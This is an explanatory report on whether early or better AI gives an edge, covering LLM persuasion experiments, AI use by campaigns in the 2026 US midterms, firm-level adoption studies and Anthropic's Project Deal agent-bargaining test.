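Smaller models can also benefit from later training. Hackenburg and colleagues added a second model to a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop. At each turn, the second model picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This raised Llama's effect from about six points to nine, matching that of the older GPT-4o. However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o that had learned from 56,283 conversations what changes people's minds. Chen and colleagues estimate a cost of $2.39 per conversation with participants from the same recruitment website, so collecting that many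 would cost about $135,000. A national party could afford this, but a single legislative campaign probably couldn't.

Such records could become a lasting advantage if one party collected them at every election and kept them private, as parties have done with voter data. The researchers withhold most transcripts of the expert experiments, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. But the same technique added only about 0.6 points to leading commercial models, so a rival without the data could rent a good model and be nearly as persuasive.

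The instructions given to a model can matter as much as the choice of model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with seven models and 19,145 people. Every model in the first experiment was more persuasive than campaign adverts. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive on average and xAI's Grok 4 the least. But when the researchers told each model to rely on information, Claude's effect rose from 17 to 20 percentage points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 20 to 11. The two were equally persuasive when each had the instructions that suited it better. A campaign that tests its instructions could therefore outperform one that simply rents the top-ranked model, until the other campaign runs the same tests.

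Open-weight models are persuasive too. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 had about 70% of the effect of Claude Sonnet 5, though both estimates are imprecise. Open models also matter because suppliers of closed models can refuse political customers. In early 2024, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic allowed campaigns to use its tools, Axios reported.

Even if both sides had the same system, its effects might not cancel out exactly. In the *Nature* study, the chatbot for Harris moved her opponents 1.6 points further than the chatbot for Trump moved his. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, every model was more persuasive when it argued for a higher minimum wage or for helping immigrants pay for college than when it argued against them. The two sides' arguments reached different people, so the difference may come from the audience rather than the models. No voter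 in these experiments heard from both sides' chatbots, though voters would if both campaigns used them.

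## Did the party that used AI more gain from it in the 2026 US midterms?

In November 2026 the Republicans lost control of both chambers of Congress. Their consultants had used AI more often than Democratic consultants had, and groups on their side had paid for most of the AI-generated adverts. The result doesn't show whether AI helped or hurt them, because their lead in using AI was narrower than the adverts suggest and the parties differed in many other ways that affect votes.

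### How far ahead Republican consultants were

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) has members who work for each party. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports online surveys of 200 members in April and May 2025 and 213 members in March 2026.

| Consultants | Use AI daily, 2025 | Use AI daily, 2026 | Find AI very effective, 2025 | Find AI very effective, 2026 |
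|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 44% | 64% | 31% | 40% |
| Democratic | 28% | 49% | 19% | 31% |
| All | 34% | 57% | 24% | 35% |

Daily use rose by about 20 points in each party, so the gap barely changed, from 16 points to 15. The full samples had margins of error of 6.9 points in 2025 and 6.7 in 2026, but only about 96 respondents came from each party in 2026, so that year's gap has a margin of about 14 points. If the 2025 sample had a similar split, the change in the gap has a margin of about 20 points. The surveys are reasonable evidence that Republican consultants were ahead in daily use, but they could easily have missed a halving of the gap. Keen users of AI may also have been more likely to respond.

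The same figures suggest that the Republican lead was roughly eight months. That is how long after the first survey Democratic use would have reached the Republicans' 2025 level if it rose steadily between the surveys. The lead is longer than the roughly three months by which the best open models trail the best closed ones, but it measures how often people use AI, not how well they use it.

Differences between large and small firms were at least as striking.

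| Size of firm | Pays for enterprise or custom AI tools | Respondent has used AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 employees | 14% | 33% |
| 6 to 25 employees | 33% | 37% |
| 26 or more employees | 61% | 49% |

AAPC also counted "advanced" use, such as building AI into a daily routine or into the services a firm sells. The parties were closer on this measure, with 60% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats reporting such use. A campaign's access to skilled AI users may therefore depend as much on which firm it can afford as on its party.

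### Why Democrats held back

Republican and Democratic consultants differed more in their attitudes to AI than in their use of it. In the 2026 survey, 56% of Republican consultants thought AI's role in campaigns over the past year had been mostly positive, compared with 21% of Democratic ones. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that many Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs. The Democratic National Committee had also limited its staff's use of AI tools. Republican strategists were using AI to simulate how voters would react to events such as the Iran war and to follow opinion on social media.

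The committee's limits covered its own employees, but not the outside consultants who do much of a campaign's work. Democratic consultants were more likely than Republican ones to use ChatGPT (77% vs. 67%) and Anthropic's Claude (45% vs. 34%). Republican consultants were more likely to use xAI's Grok (25% vs. 5%) and AI tools built specifically for politics (14% vs. 3%).

OpenAI's and Anthropic's bans on campaign use in early 2024 did not stop consultants from using their products. A year later, 76% of all AAPC respondents were using ChatGPT for work. Claude's share rose from 10% in 2025 to 42% in 2026. Consultants also use AI for proposals, meeting notes and other work that no voter sees, so these figures don't show that anyone broke a company's terms.

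Democratic-aligned investors put much more money into new campaign technology than Republican-aligned ones, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025). Startup Caucus, a Republican-aligned investor, had announced a single investment of $50,000 since 2022.

### Adverts on one side, ordinary content on both

The gap looks far wider in paid advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political adverts, published running counts of those that used AI. The table combines its counts with a total from after the election.

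| Date in 2026 | AI adverts identified | Spending on them | Republican or conservative share of adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 70% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | About 80% |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million | 90% |

The May shares come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the September figures from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October count comes from Greenwood (2026), *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, and the October party share from Amos (2026), *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*. The final row comes from Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, which also reports that the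 total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. That puts 2024 spending at about $60,000 at most.

These sums are what sponsors paid to show the adverts, excluding production costs. An advert that took an afternoon to generate counts as $5 million if a group spends $5 million on airtime. A few wealthy sponsors can therefore account for most of the total.

The project's researchers found AI adverts by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for visual signs of AI. They call the result an undercount. It is probably also biased, because a fake video of an opponent attracts reporters, while nobody outside the campaign can tell that AI drafted a script.

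The AI adverts that observers identified also made up less than 3% of spending on political adverts. Total spending passed $7 billion before the end of October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

Candidates' own material shows almost no party gap in AI use. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examined text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. Detection software flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images. The study also scored each campaign from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (only AI content). Among 6,285 candidates, after adjusting for office, funding and other differences, Republicans scored 0.003 higher than Democrats, a relative difference of about 5%. Incumbents scored 0.014 lower than challengers, or 20%.

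Challengers may use more AI because they have fewer staff, or because incumbents reuse text from earlier campaigns. A lack of money alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since better-funded candidates had slightly more AI content. Incumbents were not the heaviest users, so AI content did not simply add to their existing advantages.

In a test where half the images were made with AI, the image detector wrongly flagged 5.2% of all 340 images as AI-made. Those errors must all have come from the half made without AI, so the false alarm rate was about 10%. If the detector did as badly on campaign images, false alarms alone could account for everything it flagged. Errors that affect both parties equally also make a real difference between them look smaller.

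### How the measures can disagree

| Source | Whose activity | What it counts | Period | Republicans compared with Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAPC | Consultants | Daily use of AI at work | March 2026 | 64% and 49% |
| Wesleyan Media Project | Sponsors of paid adverts | Spending on known AI adverts | To September 2026 | 83% and 14% of the total |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues | Candidates | AI content on websites, X and in emails | 2023 to 2025 | About 5% more |

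All three could be accurate. If 6% of every candidate's posts were AI-generated and one Republican group spent $10 million showing a single AI video, a study of candidates would show equal use by the two parties, while a count of spending on AI ads would show that Republicans accounted for all of it.

The study of candidates also ends in 2025, before most of the known AI adverts appeared. Of the 33 that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by May 2026, 20 first appeared in April 2026 or later.

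Content detection of any kind can miss internal use of AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues identified 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, most often for outreach or logistics. The detectors found no AI content from 48% of them. AAPC's members valued AI most for internal work. In 2026, 38% named drafting proposals and other internal documents among its most valuable uses, while no more than 16% named videos, graphics or other creative content.

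David Kanevsky, the Republican pollster who helped run AAPC's survey, told the news outlet NOTUS before the election year that campaigns would use AI in the background and not in adverts that voters see. He was partly wrong, because AI did appear in adverts, but it may still have made the most difference in the background.

### What the defeat can and can't show

Democrats won Senate seats in Texas, Kansas, South Carolina and Michigan and took both chambers, according to *The 5 worst campaigns of the 2026 midterms* (McFall, 2026). Before the vote, strategists and experts had said that AI adverts appeared to be effective, The Express Tribune reported in *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. Early explanations of the result focused on other factors. Michael Traugott, a political scientist, told McFall that he mainly blamed the poor Republican campaigns on the candidates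 Donald Trump had promoted. Taegan Goddard, the founder of Political Wire, wrote about Republicans' misplaced faith in money.

The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and forecasters had expected the Democrats to win, though by less than they did. A Republican heading for 46% of the vote in a district would have lost whether AI added or subtracted half a point. Only a comparison with the same election without AI could show which had happened.

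Both parties also used AI, so the midterms did not compare AI with no AI. About half of Democratic consultants used it every day. Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds one percentage point to a party's vote when all its consultants use it daily, and proportionately less when fewer do. A 15-point lead in daily use would then add 0.15 of a percentage point, which would be too small to detect among the other causes of a national swing.

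Differences in spending also complicate the comparison. Political Wire's *Republicans Bought Tons of Ads But Did Anyone Watch?* (2026) reports that Republicans outspent Democrats by more than $400 million and had a financial edge in every race that mattered, but the second claim is too broad for the final weeks. The Wesleyan Media Project found that between 12 and 25 October, 93% of advertising money in Georgia's Senate race and 84% in North Carolina's supported the Democrat. In Texas, only a third supported the Democrat, who still won.

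If AI adverts were twice as effective per dollar as ordinary ones, the added effect would be equivalent to $187 million of extra advertising across all sponsors. Republicans lost despite a spending lead more than twice that size.

Campaigns also choose when and where to use AI, which can make a helpful tool look harmful. In April, Axios described Republicans as betting on AI to defend majorities that were already in danger. A party that expects to lose has more reason to try something new, as earlier parties did when they believed they had fallen behind in data. AI use could therefore correlate with losing across many elections, even if AI helped campaigns win votes.

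It is no easier to tell from single races whether AI helped. AI videos showed James Talarico, the winning Democrat in Texas, making statements he never made. The group Citizens for Sanity posted six such adverts within a few days, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which also found candidates of each party using AI in the Texas primaries. Talarico's victory doesn't show that the videos failed, since he might have won by more without them. A candidate for mayor in Louisiana partly blamed a fake video for his defeat, but that isn't proof that the video cost him votes.

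### Do voters punish AI use?

Viewers seem to like AI adverts less. That September, *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that consumers in one study were more likely to prefer adverts made by people. But people who prefer those adverts won't necessarily vote against a candidate who uses AI ones. Participants in the *Nature* study, after all, changed their views even though they knew a chatbot was trying to persuade them.

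Gueorguieva and colleagues cite evidence that fake videos are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how people feel about a particular candidate. Experts interviewed for *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) feared that voters would start to doubt real footage as well. That would hurt every campaign, including those that used no AI, and no single campaign would have much reason to stop making fake videos.

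Voters can punish a party for using AI only if they notice it, and its use was often undisclosed. By September, 78% of the money spent on known AI adverts had gone to adverts without an AI disclaimer. Gueorguieva and colleagues checked 505 X posts by candidates that contained apparently AI-made images and found no disclosure on any of them.

A hostile reaction to an advert may also have nothing to do with AI. In Ohio's race for governor, Vivek Ramaswamy ran an advert in which his opponent's estranged mother called her a liar. Members of both parties condemned it, and Ramaswamy withdrew it. He lost by about eight points. If AI had generated the same attack, observers might have blamed AI for the backlash. An experiment on voter backlash therefore has to keep the advert the same and randomly vary whether viewers learn that AI made it.

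### Designs that could find an effect

A party could test AI adverts by randomly assigning precincts (the small areas in which officials count votes) to three groups. It would use online advertising to show one group an AI-made advert, another a conventional advert with the same script, and the third neither. Comparing the first two groups would show whether making the advert with AI changed its effect, and comparing either with the third would show whether that advert had any effect. Suppose that precinct results typically vary by four percentage points after allowing for how each precinct voted last time. The party would then need about 1,000 precincts in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two groups.

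Testing a campaign's internal use of AI needs a different experiment, because that use affects the whole campaign at once. A party committee with 400 legislative candidates could give an AI system and training to 200 of them, chosen at random. If the candidates' results have a standard deviation of six points after adjusting for past voting, the committee could reliably detect only effects of about 1.7 points or more. That is a large effect for any campaign tool, so a null result would not rule out a smaller effect that could still decide close races.

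Such a trial would be most useful among small campaigns. Julie Sweet of the AAPC told NOTUS that AI helps campaigns that need many adverts but don't have $200,000 to produce them. That sum was about 0.2% of what all sides in the Texas Senate race spent on adverts in two weeks of October. For three quarters of the candidates in the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, $200,000 was either most of their funding or more than they had.

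Without an experiment, researchers can compare similar races. Gueorguieva and colleagues already record each candidate's party, incumbency and funding, the district's partisan lean and the result, so researchers could use the same method for 2026 to match candidates who differ mainly in their AI use. Differences in staff ability would still distort the comparison. Researchers could partly address this by studying consulting firms that buy an AI system for all their clients at once, since the timing of the purchase has little to do with any one client's prospects. They could then compare the change in those clients' results with the change for clients of firms that had not yet bought one.

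To test whether an advantage lasts, the committee in the second experiment could give its other 200 candidates the system after the first election and follow both groups through the next. If the early group still led after the late group had learned to use the system, the researchers would need to check whether that lead came from candidates who had won office the first time.

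## Do companies that adopt AI early pull ahead?

*Mapping AI into Production* (2026), by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, reports on an experiment with 515 startups in a ten-week online training programme in autumn 2025. All the startups had AI, but only half, chosen at random, learned how other firms had reorganised their work around it.

In *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau describes an experiment with 515 startups. Researchers randomly assigned 255 of them to weekly one-hour workshops on firms that had rebuilt their work around AI, and the other 260 to workshops on general entrepreneurship. Every startup received about $25,000 worth of computing credits and software and could attend three hours of technical classes a week.

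One of the case studies was FazeShift, which collects customers' unpaid bills. Clerks usually do this work in eight steps, copying data between spreadsheets, accounting software, bank websites and email. FazeShift had AI carry out the whole sequence and left only unusual cases to people. Nielsen explains in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* why automating the whole sequence matters. If AI halves the time for one of ten equal steps, the job takes only 5% less time. Kim, Kim and Koning use the term "mapping problem" for the difficulty of finding where AI is worth using.

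| Outcome | Startups that saw the AI case studies, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 8.8 against 6.1 (44% more) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 11 percentage points higher (18%) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% lower, or about $220,000 |
| Demand for labour | Unchanged |

### How secure the revenue result is

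The paper's abstract gives no margin of error for the revenue figure, and the largest gains were at the 90th percentile and above, so a few very successful startups could account for most of the difference. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, highlights one that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme. If the comparison group averaged $4,000 each, 23 startups as successful as that one, out of 255, would produce the whole gap.

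AI-assisted reading notes by thinkingaides in *The Mapping Problem* mention a chart in which 46.6% of the startups that saw the case studies had any revenue, compared with 48.1% of the others. If those figures are final, the workshops raised how much the best startups earned but not how many earned anything, which would be hard to reconcile with the rise in paying customers.

Buteau also reports an estimate that each extra use of AI raised revenue by 26%, which compounds to about 1.9 times the revenue for 2.7 extra uses. But this figure is not independent confirmation, because the estimate comes from the same differences in revenue and AI use.

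*AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), registered before the experiment, lists three main outcomes: the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and whether each startup was still operating six months after the programme. Revenue and demand for capital were secondary outcomes. The researchers measured demand for capital by how much investment founders expected to need, so the $220,000 is a drop in expected need, not money saved. The paper came out in March 2026, before six months had passed, so it could not report on survival. Nobody yet knows whether the gains grew, stayed the same or faded.

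### Know-how that rivals can also learn

All the startups had the same tools, so the differences must have come from the workshops. An early adopter that has worked out where AI is useful could therefore stay ahead of a rival that has only bought a subscription. But the researchers taught this in ten hours or less of workshops, plus some optional classes. A rival could also learn it from a consultant, a new employee or a published case study.

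Nielsen reports that neither startups with technically trained founders nor those already doing well gained noticeably more than other startups. This also suggests that followers can catch up once they know what to copy.

Copying would probably be slower in a large company. The median startup in the experiment had four people, who could change their working methods within days. An insurer with thousands of employees would have to change job descriptions, software and lines of authority. The case studies also came from firms that were willing to explain their methods. A firm that keeps its methods private might stay ahead longer, at least until staff leave and can take those methods elsewhere.

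### When advice helps stronger businesses more

An earlier experiment gives reason to doubt that AI advice alone lets weaker businesses catch up. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, with recruitment starting in May 2023. A random half got access through WhatsApp to an adviser built on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. The others got a standard business guide, which almost none of them mentioned using. Most of the businesses made between $15 and $340 a month in profit.

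Over the next two months, the adviser had no detectable average effect on business performance (0.05 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). But businesses that started above the median did about 15% better with the adviser, and those below it did about 8% worse. At those rates, a strong business that had earned twice as much as a weak one would then earn 2.5 times as much (2 × 1.15 ÷ 0.92).

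Weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The weaker ones more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise, which can lose money. The stronger ones picked changes that suited them, such as a new source of power during blackouts or a car wash detergent that customers wanted.

Later experiments with different designs have often found larger gains for people who start behind. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* describes a 2026 study in Argentina in which an AI assistant closed about 75% of the gap between more and less educated people on a business exercise. When the same people later worked without AI, most of the gap returned. At a Fortune 500 software firm, AI raised the productivity of less experienced customer support agents by 30% to 35%, while the most skilled agents gained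 little.

These studies are consistent with the Kenyan result because they tested different skills. A support agent can often pass on a good AI answer unchanged, but a business owner has to decide which of many suggestions to try. The startups in the 2025 experiment also had to make such choices, but they had examples to guide them and much newer models. AI may therefore narrow gaps where it does the work and widen them where results depend on the user's judgement.

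### Early losses in American factories

The experiments lasted only months. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, using Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturers. The data are from before generative AI was widely available and cover AI uses such as inspecting products and predicting when machines will fail. About 23% of factories used any AI in 2021.

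The study finds a "J-curve", in which a firm's performance falls after it adopts AI and later rises. The table shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more AI use.

| Comparison | Period | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Factories with similar staff, equipment and management | 2021 | Productivity 1.3% lower |
| Factories whose AI use depended on having AI skills on site | 2021 | Productivity 44% lower |
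| The same firms over time | 2012 to 2017 | Value added 1.9% lower |
| Firms using AI in 2017 that survived | 2017 to 2021 | Labour productivity growth 0.3 points higher, employment growth 0.8 points higher |

The 44% loss applies to only about 3% of factories, those that would not have used AI heavily without AI skills on site. These factories tended to have less digital information than others and to be away from company headquarters, so they were poorly prepared. The estimate also assumes that AI skills affect a factory's productivity only through its use of AI. A loss of 1% to 2% is a better estimate for the typical adopter.

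Factories lost output because they had to change much more than their software. AI use led them to hold more half-finished goods, buy robots and cut staff. In factories more than 25 years old, managers also dropped routines that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with front-line workers. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping these routines explains about half of the productivity loss at older factories.

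Over four years, surviving adopters gained only an extra 0.3% in labour productivity, less than a fifth of the 1.9% they had lost in value added in the earlier period. The two measures differ, and growth might speed up later, but McElheran and colleagues could not establish when the average adopter came out ahead. Their study also leaves out firms that closed, and they think their growth estimates are probably still too favourable to AI.

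Young firms did best. The study's estimates imply that firms younger than about 13 years had no initial loss, and that firms older than about 40 had no extra revenue growth afterwards. Firms that focused more on new products and markets also lost less. A firm with an average focus on them lost about 2.4%, while one a standard deviation above average lost about 1%. Trying to grow by cutting costs did not reduce the loss.

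### Is it better to wait?

A J-curve makes early adoption look worse at first, but a firm that waits may only postpone the same losses. The better choice depends on whether later adopters have an easier time, as in this made-up example of three firms.

| Year | Adopts now | Adopts in year 4, same losses | Adopts in year 4, having learned from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | −2% a year | 0 | 0 |
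| 4 | +3% | −2% | −1% |
| 5 | +3% | −2% | +3% |
| 6 | +3% | −2% | +3% |
| Total | +3% | −6% | +5% |

Each figure compares that year's output with what the firm would have produced without AI. Over six years, the early firm comes out nine points ahead if later adopters suffer the same losses, but two points behind the firm that waited if later adopters can learn from others. All three firms eventually produce 3% more, so the early firm keeps an advantage only if it has used its better years to win something lasting, such as customers.

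McElheran and colleagues expect early losses to shrink as the technology matures and know-how spreads. The startup workshops showed one way know-how can spread. Waiting also avoids some bad purchases. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard warns that companies committing early to one AI provider may find within a year that they chose the wrong one.

Rice and Guerrini (2026) provide some evidence in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* that adoption has become less costly. They used companies' calls with investors to date when 1,296 listed firms began using AI steadily, then matched each with a similar firm in the same broad sector that had not. The table shows how the adopters' yearly growth differed from that of their matches.

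| Growth per year | Before ChatGPT's release quarter | From that quarter onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.8 points slower | 0.7 points faster (could be chance) |
| Revenue per employee | 1.4 points slower | 1.6 points faster (borderline) |
| Employment | 0.3 points slower (could be chance) | 0.7 points slower |

The change could mean generative AI is easier to profit from than earlier AI. But the later period also includes firms that adopted AI before ChatGPT and were by then in their second or third year. Their results may have improved because they were reaching the rising part of the J-curve. The comparison can't separate these explanations, which have opposite implications for a firm deciding whether to wait.

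### Do adopters keep growing?

Findings on growth over several years depend on which firms a study covers. Rice and Guerrini cite earlier work, including a 2024 study by Babina and colleagues, in which firms that invested in AI expanded, often through new products. McElheran and colleagues point out that studies of this kind, which infer AI use from hiring, cover fairly large listed companies. Such companies can survive a few bad years more easily than a small manufacturer can.

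Averages also depend on which firms adopt first. Rice and Guerrini's adopters were already larger and growing faster than other firms before they used AI, so a simple comparison would have credited AI with growth that had other causes. After the researchers matched adopters with similar firms, adopters' revenue grew about one percentage point a year more slowly over roughly the first three years, averaged across the periods before and after ChatGPT. Excluding American technology companies made the difference too small to distinguish from zero.

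Other recent studies find modest gains or none. Imas describes a survey of more than 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024, which estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 4%. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, over 80% of firms reported that AI had not affected their productivity or employment in the previous three years. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that the large American companies that used AI most did not consistently earn more revenue per employee.

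One good year is also weak evidence of a lasting gain. A French study listed in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) found that AI use made productivity growth more volatile, mainly among firms that bought AI instead of developing it. Some adopters will therefore appear to pull ahead for a year and then fall back.

*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) sets out how to test whether productivity gains from AI level off over time after adoption, and whether later adopters gain less than early ones. If gains level off, late adopters can close the gap even while early adopters continue to use AI well. The paper also reports that the share of Canadian businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 6.1% in mid-2024 to 19.2% in mid-2026. Rivals are catching up in basic uptake, but about four in five businesses still did not use AI this way, so it is too early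 to see whether early adopters keep any advantage once most rivals use it too.

### Will a few large firms take more of the market?

Large firms are more likely to use AI. In the European survey, 45% of large firms had adopted it, and 24% of small ones. Large firms can also spread the benefits internally. McElheran and colleagues estimate that factories without AI had about 40% higher labour productivity if other factories in the same company used it. Small firms with a single factory can't recover their losses this way.

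Rice and Guerrini found that AI adoption slowed employment growth by 1.9 points a year at mid-sized firms but had no clear effect at large ones. They suggest that this pattern could speed up the concentration of an industry's sales in a few firms. But their revenue figures don't show large adopters pulling away. Revenue growth slowed by 1.2 points at large adopters and 1.8 at mid-sized ones, and hardly changed at small ones.

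The factory data suggest the opposite outcome. Older firms bore most of the losses, and young firms that wanted to grow did best, so AI might help newcomers displace established manufacturers. Neither study measured market shares, so both conclusions about concentration are inferences from how individual firms performed. The factory results may not apply to law firms or software companies, which have no production lines to rebuild.

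### Gains for a firm and gains against its rivals

A company can produce more without taking anything from its competitors, and few studies separate higher output from gains at competitors' expense. The table shows how close each study comes to measuring those gains.

| Study | Outcome | Comparison | Are the compared firms rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Startups' own tasks, customers and revenue | Startups in the same programme | Mostly not, as they came from many countries and industries |
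| Otis and colleagues | Own revenue and profit | Other Kenyan businesses | Mostly not |
| McElheran and colleagues | Own productivity and growth | Manufacturers in the same industry | Some may be |
| Rice and Guerrini | Own growth in revenue and staff | A similar firm in the same broad sector | Some may be |
| European survey | Own labour productivity | Other firms | Unknown |

None of these studies tracks whether an adopter's new customers came from a competitor. If they did, comparing the two companies can overstate the adopter's gain. Suppose a shop uses AI to win $10,000 of sales from the shop across the street. A researcher who compares the two finds a gap of $20,000, because one gained $10,000 and the other lost $10,000, although total sales have not changed.

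The same doubt applies to experiments inside a single company. Imas reports that AI customer service chatbots raised sales by 16% in online retail experiments. Some buyers may have spent more than they otherwise would, and others may have just switched from another retailer. If every retailer adds a chatbot, only the gain from extra spending remains.

### Can AI give an advantage that rivals can't copy?

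Wingate, Burns and Barney argue in *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that early users of AI may have a temporary advantage but not a lasting one. By their definition, a sustainable advantage must be valuable, unique to one firm and impossible for others to imitate. They accept that AI is valuable but argue that every company will be able to get it, as happened with personal computers and the internet.

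One of their examples is a group of startups that build AI therapists on similar models. At first, the company with the best instructions for its model, or the best therapy transcripts to train it on, may lead. In the long run, they expect the company with better business relationships or ways of reaching patients to win. They call such remaining differences "residual heterogeneity".

The startup experiment supports one part of this argument and weakens another. Over ten weeks, companies with access to the same AI got very different results. But workshops could teach the missing know-how, which is consistent with rivals eventually catching up. Access has also been less equal than the article predicts, though for ordinary office work the public version of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model is the same model.

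Wingate, Burns and Barney also expect human creativity to remain a source of advantage because AI is weak at going beyond its training data. They were judging models of GPT-4's generation. If that judgement no longer holds, their main argument becomes stronger, because firms will have fewer human skills in which to differ.

The main reply is that a firm needs more than AI itself. In the European survey, each extra percentage point of spending on staff training added 5.9 points to the productivity gain from AI, and each extra point on software and data added 2.4. A rival can buy the same model in a day but can't train its whole staff that fast. But training is available to any firm that pays for it, so it explains a temporary lead better than a permanent one.

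*Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) argues that a firm's returns from AI depend partly on how suited its technical field already is to AI, including what data is available. Competitors in the same field share this benefit, so it may help explain why one industry gains more from AI than another, but not why one firm outperforms its direct competitors.

An advantage that a company had before AI may last longer than one it gains from AI. Barney and Reeves think generative AI is more likely to remove a competitive advantage than to create one, but may increase the value of an advantage that rivals can't use AI to copy. Suppose one firm has 1,000 loyal customers and another has 500, and AI raises each firm's profit per customer from $10 to $12. The larger firm still earns twice as much as the smaller one, but the gap in profit grows from $5,000 to $6,000.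 The larger firm can spend the extra $1,000 on keeping its lead.

Private data is the strongest candidate for a new advantage. Nielsen argues that a firm that runs a whole process through AI can record every time an employee corrects or rejects the AI's work, then train its own model on those decisions, which competitors never see. The startup experiment did not test this idea. Wingate, Burns and Barney answer that firms draw mostly on the same public data, and that improving models will soon need only a little private data to learn a new task.

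How long a data lead lasts depends partly on how much each additional record helps. McElheran and colleagues cite research on forecasting in which the benefits of more data diminish at a "square root" rate. In its simplest form, this means a firm needs four times as much data to halve its errors. Suppose an early adopter has 40,000 records and an error rate of 5%, and a follower has 10,000 records and an error rate of 10%. After each collects another 60,000, their error rates are about 3.2% and 3.8%. The early adopter still has 30,000 more records, but the gap in error rates has shrunk from 5 percentage points to about 0.6.

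The result is different if better forecasts attract more customers, who then supply more data. If the early adopter still has four times as many records when the follower reaches 100,000, its error rate is about 1.6%, compared with 3.2% for the follower. The gap in percentage points has narrowed, but the early adopter still makes half as many errors. To find out which case applies, researchers would need to track competing firms' data and customers for several years after both have adopted AI.

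## What happens when one trader has better AI than another?

When two people haggle over a price, each dollar one gains comes from the other. Studies of bargaining can therefore show whether better AI takes money from the other side, which most studies of company revenue can't. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long test in December 2025 in which AI agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office.

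Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude what they wanted to buy or sell, at what price and in what style. Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office messaging system without consulting anyone. In the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know that the models differed. The same people and goods appeared in all four markets, so Anthropic could compare how each person and item did with each model.

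| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.2 higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. The median price was $12 and the average was $20.05, so the price effects were 12% or 13% of the average. Some gaps were much wider. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

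Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading small items with colleagues, in a market that Anthropic did not make especially competitive. Anthropic also sells both models. The price effects cover only completed deals, so they may be overstated if Opus was better at finding promising trades. More deals don't always benefit the owner either. One employee's agent bought the same snowboard he already had.

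### Losses that nobody notices

People rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be chance, but a sample of 28 could also miss a moderate preference. There is therefore stronger evidence that Haiku's users lost money than that they couldn't tell.

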